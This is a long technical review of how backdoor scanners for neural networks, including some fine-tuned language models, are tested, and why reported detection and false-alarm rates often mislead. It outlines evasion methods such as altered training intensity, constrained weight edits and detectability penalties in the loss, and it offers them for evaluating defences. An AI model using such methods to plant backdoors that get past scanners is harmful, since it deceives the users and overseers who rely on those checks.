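Overall accuracy is no help here. A program that passes every model is right 99.9% of the time when one model in a thousand has a backdoor, while the scanner in the example is right 95% of the time. Pichler and colleagues avoid this by measuring a detector's risk as though half the models had backdoors:

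risk = ½ × (share of backdoored models missed + share of clean models flagged)

This gives the scanner a risk of 5% and the program that passes everything a risk of 50%. It is a sensible choice for proving limits on detection, but a user can't judge from it how far to trust an alarm.

That would require knowing the true share of backdoored models among those on offer, which nobody knows. The figure of one in a thousand is only an illustration. Counts of malicious files in public repositories don't give the share, because they can include a different kind of attack. Microsoft distinguishes backdoors that a model has learned in its weights from malware hidden in a model's files, which runs when somebody loads the model and can be looked for with ordinary malware scanners. The share surely also varies by source, so the user shouldn't assume the same starting probability for a model from an anonymous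 account as for one from a well-known company.

### What ten detections out of ten can show

Suppose a scanner catches all ten backdoored models in a test. Its true detection rate could still be well below 100%. If the rate is p, the chance of ten detections in a row is p¹⁰, and this falls to 2.5% when

p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

So the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate from about 69% to 100%. (The 2.5% is half of the remaining 5%, because the standard method allows for error in both directions.) Statisticians call this range a Clopper–Pearson interval. *IDEA* (2026), which tests a detector of triggered inputs, reports this interval with each false positive rate, and papers on scanners could easily do the same.

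The calculation is especially useful when a scanner has been tested on few clean models. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The confidence intervals run from 74% to 96% for the detection rate and from 0% to 25% for the false positive rate. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, about one alarm in 280 would be right at a false positive rate of 25%, and every alarm would be right at a rate of zero. The test therefore barely constrains the PPV. This uncertainty can easily be lost when later papers cite the result. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) treats it as the standard to beat and describes it as having "no false positives", without giving the number of clean models.

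If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, the false positive rate must be below about 0.1% for at least half of the alarms to be correct. Showing a rate that low with the same kind of interval takes about 3,700 clean models with no false alarms. The twelve TrojAI rounds in which the testers looked for commonly misclassified clean models had 1,730 clean models in total.

All of these intervals assume that the test models are a random draw from the models the user cares about. Ten models that one team made with the same attack and settings are closer to ten repetitions of one case. If the scanner catches the first, it will probably catch the others, but these results are little evidence that it would catch a different attack. So the 69% lower limit on the detection rate applies only to more models of the same kind, and the test sets no lower limit for a backdoor made by a stranger.

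### Thresholds that fail on other models

To turn a scanner's score into a verdict, someone has to set a threshold using some collection of models. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) examined three scanners with fixed thresholds, including Neural Cleanse, and found that the thresholds were no longer the best once the network design or the dataset changed.

Changes in training can have the same effect. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) tested Neural Cleanse on the BadNets attack it was designed to catch. The attacker trained on the poisoned data with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one hundredth of that used for clean data. This made the backdoor weaker and the target class less unusual, and half of the backdoored models fell below the detection threshold.

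Clean models can cross a threshold for similar reasons. Khilar's scanner compares the weights of a fine-tuned language model with those of the model it started from, using a few other clean fine-tuned models to learn which differences are normal. The threshold was the highest score among some further clean models. All of these clean models had been trained in much the same way, and when Khilar tried clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms and missed no backdoors in that test. This repairs that particular fault well, but the test included only six clean models, and zero false alarms among six is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 46%. For one of the three families of language model in the study, the threshold was set using a single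 clean model.

Statistical theory offers a guarantee, with a condition attached. *InstantForget* (2026) sets the threshold of an input detector so that it flags a chosen share q of n clean examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true false positive rate ≤ q + √[ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n]

The condition is that the calibration examples and the later clean examples are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in the same way. Clean models with a new learning rate break it. The guarantee also says nothing about how many triggered inputs the detector will catch, as the paper points out. And it is expensive to apply to scanners, where each example is a whole trained model. With 160 clean models, the number that *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* used for calibration, and 95% confidence, the second term is nearly 11 percentage points. Getting it down to one point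 would take more than 18,000 models. (The bound is a cautious one, so the real error may be smaller.)

The rule for choosing a threshold also matters. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* calibrated its scanner on those 160 clean models and 864 backdoored ones, and chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the PPV. Flagging every model in that mixture gives an F1 of 0.92 out of 1, so maximising F1 does little to limit false alarms. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) instead maximises Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The mixture doesn't affect J, but a one-point rise in the false positive rate lowers J only as much as a one-point fall in the true positive rate. When backdoors are rare, accepting one more point of false positives to gain a point of true positives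 can add hundreds of false alarms for each extra backdoor found.

Some thresholds do seem to carry over to new attacks and models. *HalluProbe* (2026), which scans models that take both images and text, calibrated its threshold on one attack and tested it on others, then did the same across different underlying models. Accuracy changed only slightly with the choice of calibration set. The paper suggests this is because its method pushes the scores of clean and backdoored models so far apart that the exact threshold hardly matters. This is encouraging for those attacks and models, but a threshold that works on new attacks may still wrongly flag clean models with unusual training.

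A test set therefore needs clean models as varied as the ones a user might download. Many of those are fine-tuned versions of other models, trained by different people at different learning rates and on unusual subjects. TrojAI's scanners made more mistakes on clean models that had been strongly trained against adversarial examples. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* marked one clean model as suspicious because of an unusual reaction to "calc.exe", the Windows calculator program, and two others because of special tokens. Harmless models can also have behaviors that look like backdoors. A company might train its chatbot to answer the word "HELP" with a fixed menu, and a scanner looking for strings that force a fixed reply might well flag it. If all the clean models in a test are copies of the backdoored ones without the poison, the test will miss false alarms like these.

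### How natural trojans blur the count

Some clean models contain natural trojans, which makes it unclear which alarms are false. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe a clean classifier that labels 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos when a small patch showing a junco's eyes and beak is added. They estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In one of these models, two classes of road sign were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A patch resembling the symbol made the model mistake one class for the other, and two scanners reported a backdoor.

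The number of such alarms depends on how large a trigger the scanner is allowed to look for. The planted patches in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner has to allow patches of up to 3,200 pixels to look for them all. When Liu and colleagues set that limit for ABS, a trigger-inversion scanner, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. With a smaller limit, ABS raised far fewer false alarms but could no longer look for the largest planted triggers at full size.

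Their own method checks whether a recovered trigger consists of the same internal features that ordinarily separate the two classes. If it does, they treat the trigger as natural and dismiss the alarm. This removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms, but it also missed up to 30% more of the planted backdoors. An attacker could presumably evade detection by choosing a trigger that looks like the target class.

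Dropping those alarms is an improvement only if the definition of a backdoor excludes natural triggers. A false positive rate means little unless the paper also reports its definition and whether anyone searched the "clean" models for working triggers.

### When a costly miss justifies false alarms

One reply to the base-rate problem is that false alarms are a small price to pay. If a missed backdoor could crash a car or open a power station to an attacker, perhaps it doesn't matter that most alarms are wrong. This can be correct. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile when

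cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm > (FPR ÷ TPR) × (1 − π) ÷ π

For the scanner with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the right-hand side is about 53 if one model in a thousand has a backdoor. A missed backdoor in a safety system could easily cost 53 times as much as looking for another model. But if only one model in a hundred thousand has a backdoor, the right-hand side is more than 5,000. Since nobody knows π, users can't be sure whether their cost ratio exceeds the right-hand side unless one cost is far larger than the other.

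The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the user does next. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested a tool that looks for a backdoor and repairs the model if it finds one. The tool wrongly flagged 12 clean models, a quarter of those tested. Repairing them lowered their accuracy by 2.7 points on average and by 4.7 at most. Two other repair methods removed real backdoors as thoroughly but lowered the accuracy of clean models by between 20 and 31 points on average. With the gentler repair, an owner who is seriously worried might tolerate a false positive rate of about 25%, although a small average loss can hide a large one in a single class. The same rate would be intolerable for a public repository that deleted every flagged model or accused its publisher of sabotage.

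A second test can identify some false alarms before anyone acts on them. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its errors were independent, two alarms would raise the probability of a backdoor from one in a thousand to about 27%. But two trigger-inversion scanners may well find the same natural trigger, and then the second alarm adds very little evidence. An investigator would do better to use a different kind of test, such as running the same search on comparable clean models.

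If a missed backdoor would do serious harm, the true positive rate also matters more, and it is the number a user has least reason to trust when the attack is unknown. In the example, a model that passes the scan has about one chance in 19,000 of containing a backdoor. If the scanner catches only half of real backdoors instead of 95%, the chance is about one in 1,900, which is only about half the one in a thousand the user started with. That pass gives little reassurance to a user who needs to avoid misses, even if they were willing to accept many false alarms.

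## Testing on known attacks and on the attacks a defence was built for

A user who needs to avoid misses wants to know how a scanner does on backdoors that strangers plant. Researchers can measure only how it does on backdoors they planted themselves, and they seldom spell out how they get from one to the other. For a scanner that someone has tested on five kinds of attack, the argument would be:

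1. The scanner catches backdoors planted with attacks A, B, C, D and E.
2. Attacks A to E represent the attacks that a user will meet.
3. So the scanner will catch the backdoors that a user will meet.

A careful experiment can show that the scanner catches attacks A to E, but not that these attacks are representative of what attackers do, because no attackers took part in it.

In most of machine learning, it is fairly safe to assume that the test cases represent future cases. A program that reads this year's handwritten postcodes correctly will probably read next year's too, because nobody changes their handwriting to defeat it. But someone who plants a backdoor wants to defeat the scanner. The claim that attacks A to E are representative can therefore fail in two ways: the five attacks may cover only a small part of what is possible, or an attacker may look at what the scanner catches and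 do something else. Adding more attacks to the benchmark helps with the first problem but much less with the second, because an attacker can read the new benchmark too.

Suppose a share q of attackers use methods like the tested ones. Then

detection rate in the field = q × (rate on tested attacks) + (1 − q) × (rate on other attacks)

A scanner that catches 95% of backdoors from tested attacks and 10% of the rest would catch 86.5% of real backdoors if nine in ten attackers used the tested methods, but only 52.5% if half did. The usual experiment measures only the 95% figure. Nobody knows what share of attackers use the tested methods, because so few real backdoors have been found, and that share could fall once a scanner becomes popular.

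### What 183 papers tested against

The survey by Abad and colleagues shows that testing has been narrow. It covers the backdoor-defence papers from nine leading AI and computer security conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two popular defences from elsewhere, and records what each paper tested.

Most papers used three datasets, one to three types of network, and one to five attacks. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was by far the most common dataset. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes and is much closer to what a real image classifier has to handle.

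Abad and colleagues also report how many defences are tested on easy datasets, but their claim is inconsistent. In their introduction they write that over 73% are evaluated "on MNIST or CIFAR-10" (MNIST is a set of handwritten digits), while in their conclusion they write that 73% are evaluated *only* on those two, which is a much more serious criticism. The milder version is probably right, because the survey found that most papers use three datasets, and a paper that used only MNIST and CIFAR-10 would have at most two.

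The few attacks that researchers tested were also old. The two most often tested, BadNets and Blend, both date from 2017. Blend fades a pattern over the whole image instead of adding a patch. The survey dates SIG, the newest of the five most popular attacks, to 2021. That date is doubtful because the reference next to it is to a paper about a detector, but even an attack from 2021 would be old for a survey that covers work up to 2025. Most of the tested attacks used visible triggers and false labels. Few papers tried clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels and so look less suspicious to anyone checking the data.

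New kinds of attack keep appearing. BadBone and MetaBackdoor, both from 2026, are outside the types that these papers usually test, so a good score on BadNets and Blend is little evidence that a defence would detect either one.

About 58% of the surveyed papers considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. These figures are higher than the survey's introduction suggests, which says that researchers "almost never" do such tests. But a paper can count as considering an adaptive attacker however little time its researchers spent on the attack.

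Only 9 of the 183 papers reported any measurement of how well hidden their test attacks were. Without such a measurement, a reader can't tell whether a defence caught a well-hidden backdoor or an obvious one.

### The same defences in other settings

Abad and colleagues then ran some of the defences to see whether good results on easy tests carry over to harder ones. They used MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), four network designs, five published attacks, and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time. Their paper gives the number of defences as 16 in some places and 15 in others, but the full list has 16 names.

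Changing the dataset made the biggest difference. NAD, which repairs a suspect model by fine-tuning it with guidance from a second network, was among the best defences on both smaller datasets. It kept average accuracy between 62% and 68% on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it left accuracy at 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Several other defences also ruined the model's accuracy, and most of the rest left the backdoor working.

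The one clear success on ImageNet-1K was Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data before training. It held the attack success rate (ASR) to about 1% and kept accuracy near 71%. This success didn't carry over to CIFAR-100, which ought to be easier. There, Metasift reduced accuracy to between 9% and 13%, and the ASR was still 68% at the highest poisoning rate.

To compare how steady the defences were, Abad and colleagues calculated a score for each one:

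score = average over experiments and datasets of |ASR on this dataset − mean ASR across datasets|

A defence that leaves the same ASR on every dataset scores zero. Three defences came close to zero, but I-BAU had cut accuracy on ImageNet-1K to about 1% or 2%, Trap and Replace had cut it to about 14%, and PDB had failed on that dataset altogether. As with ASR itself, a defence can do well on this score by making every model inaccurate.

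How well Trap and Replace worked also depended on the network's design. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the attack success rate to about 7% in a DenseNet, a convolutional network, the type most defence papers use. In a vision transformer, a newer design, the rate stayed at about 51%.

Results also depended on the trigger. On CIFAR-100, the defences NAD and PDB cut the attack success rate (ASR) of simple triggers to 1% or less while keeping accuracy at 60% to 70%. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, was much harder to remove. The defences that lowered its ASR most also reduced accuracy to below 10%, and the best compromise, from Trap and Replace, left an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. The three scanners in the study also caught working BadNets backdoors but missed working Narcissus ones.

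These results are a weak basis for ranking the defences. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, which they say probably made several look worse than they are. Metasift, for example, works on ImageNet-1K but wrecks models on CIFAR-100, possibly because its settings are wrong for CIFAR-100. Two of the five attacks hardly worked on MNIST or ImageNet-1K even without a defence, and one of them, Narcissus, had an ASR below 2% on both. The comparison of triggers on ImageNet-1K therefore depends on the other three attacks. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, the final ASR also varied a good deal for more than half of the defences.

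Results at default settings are a fair guide to what users would get when a repaired model still has a working backdoor, because the owner won't notice and has no reason to adjust the settings. They are a less reliable guide when the model drops to 0.1% accuracy, since the owner will notice at once and can adjust them.

### Testing a defence on its own assumption

Every defence assumes something about backdoors, and its developers naturally test it on backdoors that fit. This can make the test circular:

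1. The developers assume that backdoors have some property, such as a small trigger.
2. They build a detector that looks for this property.
3. They plant backdoors that have it.
4. The detector finds them.

The result shows that the search works when the property is present and, if the test includes clean models, that clean models seldom have it. But the developers put the property there themselves, so the result is no evidence that an attacker would do the same.

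Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, which looks for small triggers, mostly on attacks whose triggers were small white squares. If a defence looks for poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups in a network's internal representations, its developers can likewise test it on attacks that produce such groups.

The assumption can be less obvious than the size of a patch. ABS assumes that one neuron or a small group of them carries the backdoor. It changes the activity of neurons one at a time, looks for any that sharply raise the score of a single class, and searches for a trigger that activates them. Its published code classifies a model as backdoored if the trigger ABS finds works on more than 88% of images.

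Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, tested the ABS scanner on the kind of attack it was built for, in which a small fixed patch works on every class. They varied the share of poisoned training images. With 11% or 1.5% of the images poisoned, the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time, but ABS missed it and gave the model about the same scores as a clean one. They suggest that poisoning half of the training data concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it across many.

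If that is right, whether the assumption holds depends on the poisoning rate, which the experimenter picks. An attacker would pick a low rate, since 50% poisoning is easy to notice. ABS's developers listed poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50% but, according to Qiu and colleagues, reported a single detection score without making clear which rate it was for.

A meta-classifier can fail in the same way, even without an explicit assumption. It learns whatever separates the clean models from the backdoored ones in its training set, and the backdoor may not be the only difference. Qiu and colleagues tested a detector by Xu and colleagues that had averaged an AUC above 97% on the attacks it was trained for. They made new test sets of 256 clean and 256 backdoored models, changing one training setting at a time.

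Xu and colleagues trained their test models for four passes through the data. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean models for eight passes and left the backdoored ones unchanged, the AUC for patch triggers on small photographs fell almost to 50%, because the extra training raised the clean models' scores until they looked backdoored. On a larger type of network, with both clean and backdoored models trained for 50 passes, the AUC was 43.2%, slightly worse than guessing. At least in these tests, the detector's scores depended on how long a model had trained as well as on whether it had a backdoor.

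A user could try to avoid this by building a new set of training models that match the suspect model, but they would need to know how a stranger trained it. Building the set is also slow. Qiu and colleagues needed 14 hours to train the 4,096 partly trained models for one detector, compared with about an hour to train one good model from scratch. A user who outsourced training to save effort would do better to train the model themselves.

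### Neural Cleanse on its own ground

Qiu and colleagues took the reasonable view that a defence should be judged only on the attacks it claims to handle, and still found two cases in which Neural Cleanse fails.

One is any classifier with only two classes, such as a spam filter. Neural Cleanse compares the size of each class's pattern with the median, but with two classes there are just two sizes, t₁ and t₂. Let t₁ be the smaller. The median is halfway between them, so both sizes are the same distance from it:

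d = (t₂ − t₁) ÷ 2

The median of the two distances (the MAD) is therefore also d, and the anomaly index is

d ÷ (1.4826 × d) ≈ 0.67

For a two-class model, the pattern sizes cancel out of the index, which is 0.67 whether the patterns cover 60 and 70 pixels or 2 and 700. Since the threshold is 2, Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model. No other threshold would help, because clean and backdoored models get the same index. The sizes themselves might still reveal the backdoor, but the index discards that information.

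Neural Cleanse can also fail on deep networks, which have many layers. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of eight combinations of network design and dataset, with a trigger that covered about 3.5% of the image. All the backdoors worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse told the clean model from the backdoored one in only one combination. It flagged both models in two others and neither model in the remaining five. As the networks got deeper, the patterns Neural Cleanse recovered looked less like the trigger and more like ordinary features of the target class.

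One pair of models per combination is too few to estimate how often the scanner fails on deep networks, and a different threshold might have avoided some of the failures. These limits don't apply to the two-class result, which follows from the formula. Testing on ten-class digits could not have revealed that failure.

An attacker needs no ingenuity to cause these failures. Someone who had never heard of Neural Cleanse could plant the most familiar backdoor in the literature and escape detection just because the network was a spam filter. So an experiment in which a scanner catches attacks A to E shows only that it catches them in the kinds of networks tested, on the same tasks and with the same training.

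### Changing only the training

Yan and colleagues studied how much training alone can matter. They kept the trigger and the attacker's aim the same and varied only how intensely they trained the model on the poisoned examples.

They trained three versions of each backdoor: ordinary, "conservative" and "aggressive". Conservative training uses fewer poisoned examples and smaller adjustments to the weights, and it stops as soon as the backdoor works well enough. Aggressive training uses larger adjustments and continues long after that point. The triggers were a rare word, a whole sentence and an unusual sentence structure, each planted in classifiers for two tasks, film reviews and hate speech. They then ran three detectors: PICCOLO and DBS, which use trigger inversion, and a meta-classifier based on statistics of the weights. This gives 18 comparisons between ordinary training and each alternative.

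Conservative and aggressive training each made detection harder in 12 of the 18 comparisons. In the others, detection stayed the same or got easier. The largest drop was on hate speech, where the share of backdoored models the meta-classifier caught fell from 100% to 0%. In a larger network, the meta-classifier also caught every backdoor with a sentence trigger after ordinary training and none after aggressive training. On a small Llama model, it caught 77% after ordinary training, 17% after conservative training and 7% after aggressive training.

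The attackers lost very little by doing this. In the main experiment, the backdoors worked on 74% to 91% of triggered inputs after conservative training, compared with 75% to 98% after ordinary training. After aggressive training, most of them worked every time. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed.

Yan and colleagues examined one backdoor to see why the detectors failed. Trigger inversion treats a string with a very low error for the target class as a sign of a backdoor. The error at the true trigger was about 0.6 after ordinary training but about 5.0 after conservative training, which stopped before the error could fall further. A scanner could therefore test the exact trigger and not flag it. Aggressive training teaches the model to respond to the exact trigger but not to anything close to it, so a gradient-based search gets no signal that it is near the trigger. It also changes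 the weights so much that the model no longer resembles the backdoored models the meta-classifier was trained on.

An attacker still needs some luck or some knowledge of the defence. Conservative training worked better against PICCOLO, and aggressive training worked better against DBS and the meta-classifier, so the wrong choice might help the defender. In the hate-speech models, DBS found the trigger, a single rare word, fairly reliably under either kind of training, probably because one rare word is easy to reconstruct. The main comparisons covered only two-class classifiers.

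Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained models to the meta-classifier's training set. This would probably fix the weakness they found, but the developers would still be testing only on kinds of training they had thought of, and the detector could fail on others.

### TrojAI's detectors on later models

The TrojAI competitions offer a rare chance to see how detectors perform on backdoors their developers had not yet encountered. Reese and colleagues describe a study in which the programme's testers ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two.

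The testers wanted to distinguish overfitted detectors, which have memorised the models they were trained on, from overspecialised detectors, which have learned to handle only the kind of model used in one round.

To check for overfitting, they compared scores on the training models, the secret test models, and a further set held back from the ordinary test. Some detectors did much better on the training models than on the others, a sign of memorising. One team's early entries in the February round were excellent on the training models and poor on everything else, and a later entry improved on the secret models but got worse on the training ones. No team did much better on the secret test models than on the held-back set, so it seems nobody learned the test answers through repeated submissions.

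Overspecialisation was harder to overcome. Two teams' detectors did well on the August models but were only a little better than poor on the December models, and one of these teams did badly on the February models. Another team did well on the December models but poorly on the August and February ones. One team's February detectors generalised better, also doing well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme.

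This success is limited, though, because the team had already taken part in the August and December rounds by February and so knew those attacks. A user needs a detector that can catch backdoors planted after it was built. The relevant results are those of earlier detectors on later models, and none of the strong detectors in the study did well on a later round.

A TrojAI round probably differs more from real-world conditions than from another round. All three rounds used models built by the same organisation for the same task, classifying images. The testers couldn't try detectors on a different kind of task, because each detector worked only on the kind it was made for. Keeping the test models secret is a good protection against memorising, but if they are built the same way as the training models, testers can't use them to find out how well a detector works on models built differently.

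### Conspicuous in one place, hidden in another

Part of the difficulty in choosing representative attacks is that there is no single scale from obvious to well hidden. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, a study from October 2026, measured ten attacks on image classifiers in three places: the altered image, the network's internal representations, and the network's components and weights. They used four datasets and three network designs. This is how they summarise the traces that each family of attacks leaves:

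| Kind of attack | In the image | In internal representations | In components and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or blended pattern | low to mixed | high | high |
| Nearly invisible change | low | mixed | mixed to high |
| Designed to avoid separate groups | mixed | low | mixed |
| Clean-label | high | low to mixed | low |
| Attacker controls training or edits the model | mixed | high | mixed to high |

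No attack family is low in every column. On CIFAR-10, for example, WaNet, which bends the image very slightly, changed the pixels a little over a quarter as much as the BadNets patch did, by average squared difference. But inside the network, the most affected channel (a group of neurons that respond to one feature) changed nearly three times as much as with BadNets. Which attack seems better hidden may therefore depend on whether a person inspects the images or the channels.

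Even within one column, the choice of measure can change how conspicuous an attack looks. DFBA edits a model directly and runs the backdoor through a single channel in each layer. Measured by the most affected channel, it scored 413 on CIFAR-10, while none of the other attacks scored above 15. Another measure weights each channel's response to the trigger by its influence on the output, then averages over all channels. By that measure, DFBA looked less conspicuous than BadNets.

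BadNets and Blend, the two attacks on the survey's list that defence papers test most, belong to the family in the top row, which leaves strong traces both in internal representations and in components and weights. A scanner that looks for either kind of trace can detect them easily. Good results on both attacks are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem, because both are easy to detect for the same reason.

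These measurements have limits. The family labels are rough. Narcissus and Grond are both in the "clean-label" row, but on CIFAR-10 Narcissus changed test images nearly 40 times as much as Grond, measured by squared difference. An attack can also look well hidden because it doesn't work. In one test on small photographs, BppAttack left almost no trace in the internal representations, but its attack success rate was under 5%. Many of the measurements also need inputs that carry the trigger, so they can show that a trace exists, but a user without the trigger may have no way to look for it.

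Tajalli and colleagues conclude that nobody should call an attack stealthy based on one measure or because it escaped one defence. By the same reasoning, a detector that catches a "stealthy" attack is impressive only if the attack was hard to see in what the detector examined.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Adaptive testing is the usual remedy for circular tests. The tester plays an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs a backdoor to get past it. A common method is to add a penalty to the training objective:

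total loss = error on ordinary inputs + error on triggered inputs + λ × (what the detector measures)

Error on triggered inputs means failure to give the attacker's chosen answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for being detectable. The network is then trained to do its normal job, respond to the trigger and keep the detector's score low, all at once. If the detector looks for separate groups in the internal representations, the penalty can be the distance between those groups.

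Qiu and colleagues did something similar to ABS. They started from a clean model and planted a backdoor while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. This forces the backdoor to spread across many neurons, which is what ABS assumes won't happen. They even poisoned half of the training images, the rate that favours ABS. The backdoor worked more than 99% of the time, and the highest score ABS gave was 0.218, compared with 0.212 for the clean model and a threshold of 0.88. With another network design, the backdoored model scored lower than the clean one. (They present this as an ordinary weakness of ABS instead of an adaptive attack, but they chose the method because it breaks the scanner's assumption.)

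A successful adaptive attack shows that an evasive backdoor exists, and anyone can check it. A failed one shows only that the people who tried it didn't find such a backdoor with the time and methods they had. They may have missed an easy way to make one. The penalty for detection might also have been hard to optimise, for example because the detector's score moves in jumps. A better attacker could get around that technical problem.

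When a paper proposes a defence, the defence's inventors normally run the adaptive attacks against it themselves. They know the defence better than anyone, but a strong attack would spoil their paper, so they have little reason to keep trying after the first few attempts fail. The 58% of surveyed papers that consider an adaptive attacker include tests like these, so that figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of defences that have faced a serious adaptive attack.

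A defence that survives its adaptive test may still fail under ordinary conditions. It may catch an attacker who uses elaborate means to hide from it, but miss one who happens to evade it by training the model in an unusual way. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend testing simple attacks as well as adaptive ones.

Trying to evade detection can make an attack less reliable, which helps the defender. In the study by Tajalli and colleagues, the two attacks that try to avoid forming separate groups were erratic. One of them, Adap-Patch, had an ASR of only 30% on CIFAR-10 when the researchers poisoned 5% of the images, although it reached 92% with far fewer poisoned images. An attack that avoids one detector may also show up in another that checks for something different, so running several different scanners makes the attacker's job harder. It is difficult to say how much harder, since an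 attacker can add a penalty for each scanner they know about.

### What catching common attacks is worth

A defender of the usual tests could answer that this standard is too demanding. Antivirus programs are useful even though new viruses get past them. Many attackers will be lazy or inexpert and will run published BadNets code with its default settings, so a scanner that stops them is useful too. Yan and colleagues defend their use of old triggers on similar grounds, calling fixed words and sentences the most general and practical kind in real attacks.

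This is a good reason to use scanners, but it assumes that q is high in the formula for the detection rate in the field. That assumption may well be right for somebody worried about pranksters. It seems less safe for an intelligence agency, because its opponents can test their backdoors on every public scanner first.

The reply supports the claim that a scanner catches most backdoors planted with the tested methods in networks like those tested. It also supports the claim that using the scanner makes attacks harder, provided that evading it takes extra effort or makes the attack less effective. It doesn't show that a model which passes the scan has no backdoor, or even that it probably has no backdoor of an unfamiliar kind.

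Even the modest claim that a scanner stops common attacks needs better tests than many scanners have had. Lazy attackers use different poisoning rates and stop training at different points. Some will set the learning rate too high and train for a long time, which was enough to defeat a meta-classifier in experiments by Yan and colleagues. To support the claim, a scanner's developers have to plant common attacks in the many slightly different ways that careless people would. The tests of Neural Cleanse support the claim that it catches small patches in networks like the ones tested, but they don't support any such claim for a spam filter.

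## What has been proved about detecting unknown backdoors

Unlike a test on planted backdoors, a mathematical proof can cover every attack that fits a definition, including attacks nobody has tried, and it doesn't need a set of models already known to have backdoors or not. Researchers have proved several results about backdoors since 2022. Some show that no detector can catch every backdoor, while others guarantee protection under stated conditions. How much a result tells a user depends on how closely their model matches its conditions.

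### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues treat a scanner as a statistical test. Honest training examples come from a distribution P₀. The attacker replaces a share γ of them with examples from another distribution, P_b, so the poisoned dataset follows

P₁ = (1 − γ) · P₀ + γ · P_b

Somebody trains a network on N examples from either P₀ or P₁, and the detector has to identify which one the examples came from. Guessing gives a risk of 50%, where risk is again the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

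An ordinary scanner has the trained network and perhaps some clean examples. Pichler and colleagues compare it with three detectors that know more:

| Detector | What it has to work with |
|---|---|
| Type 0 (an ordinary scanner) | the trained network and some clean examples |
| Type 1 | the training data and some clean examples |
| Type 2 | the training data and exact knowledge of P₀ |
| Type 3 | the training data and exact knowledge of both P₀ and P_b |

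Each detector can do at least as well as the one above it. For example, someone with the training data can train the network themselves, and someone who knows P₀ can generate clean examples. So if a detector that knows P₀ exactly must fail, an ordinary scanner must fail too.

No test can separate two identical distributions, so the theorem has to assume some difference between honest and poisoned examples. Pichler and colleagues assume a large difference, requiring the total variation distance between P₀ and P_b to be at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With β = 0.001, the distributions hardly overlap, and a detector that knew both could usually tell them apart using a modest number of poisoned examples.

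The theorem concerns a detector that knows P₀ but not P_b. If there are infinitely many possible examples, its worst-case risk is 50%, however large the training set. If there are K possible examples, it can keep its risk at or below α against every allowed pair of distributions only if

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √[¼ (ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) · ln(1/(2α))]

Take colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values, so K = 256³⁰⁷², or about 10^7398.1. For a risk of 10% and β = 0.001, the last logarithm is ln 5, or about 1.61, and the other small terms make no difference. The bound is then

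N ≥ √(0.001 × 10^7398.1 × 1.61) ≈ 10^3697.7

The paper's table gives 10^3697 for CIFAR-10, which agrees after rounding down. CIFAR-10 actually has 50,000 training images. The bound is realistic only for very small tabular datasets, such as a classic set of flower measurements, for which it is about 60.

The proof uses a version of the birthday problem. In the proof, honest images are pure random noise, so all K possible images are equally likely. The attacker makes a secret random list of βK images and draws the poisoned examples from it. A detector without access to the list can distinguish these examples from other random images only if some of them repeat. Repeats are rare until the number of draws approaches the square root of the length of the list, which is why the bound contains a square root. When repeats are rare, a detector can't do well on average over all such lists, so it fails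 on at least one of them.

This is a worst-case result. For every detector, some combination of honest data and attack defeats it, but the combination can be different for each detector. The result doesn't imply that BadNets or any other typical attack escapes detection. The figure of 10^3697 images is also what the worst possible dataset would require. CIFAR-10 may need far fewer, because real photographs, unlike random noise, have regularities that a detector can use.

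The theorem also differs from the usual idea of a backdoor because its definition requires P_b to differ from P₀ but doesn't require the trained network to respond to a trigger. The attacker in the proof tampers with the data but may gain no control over the network. Pichler and colleagues partly fill this gap with a small example of 150 points in a plane, divided into two classes. Their detector applies a standard test for anomalies to the points' positions along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows the direction poisons half of the data without changing the positions along it. The classifier's decision boundary moves, but the test doesn't detect the attack (p = 0.24). This is a small adaptive attack, although a detector that checks only one direction is easy to fool.

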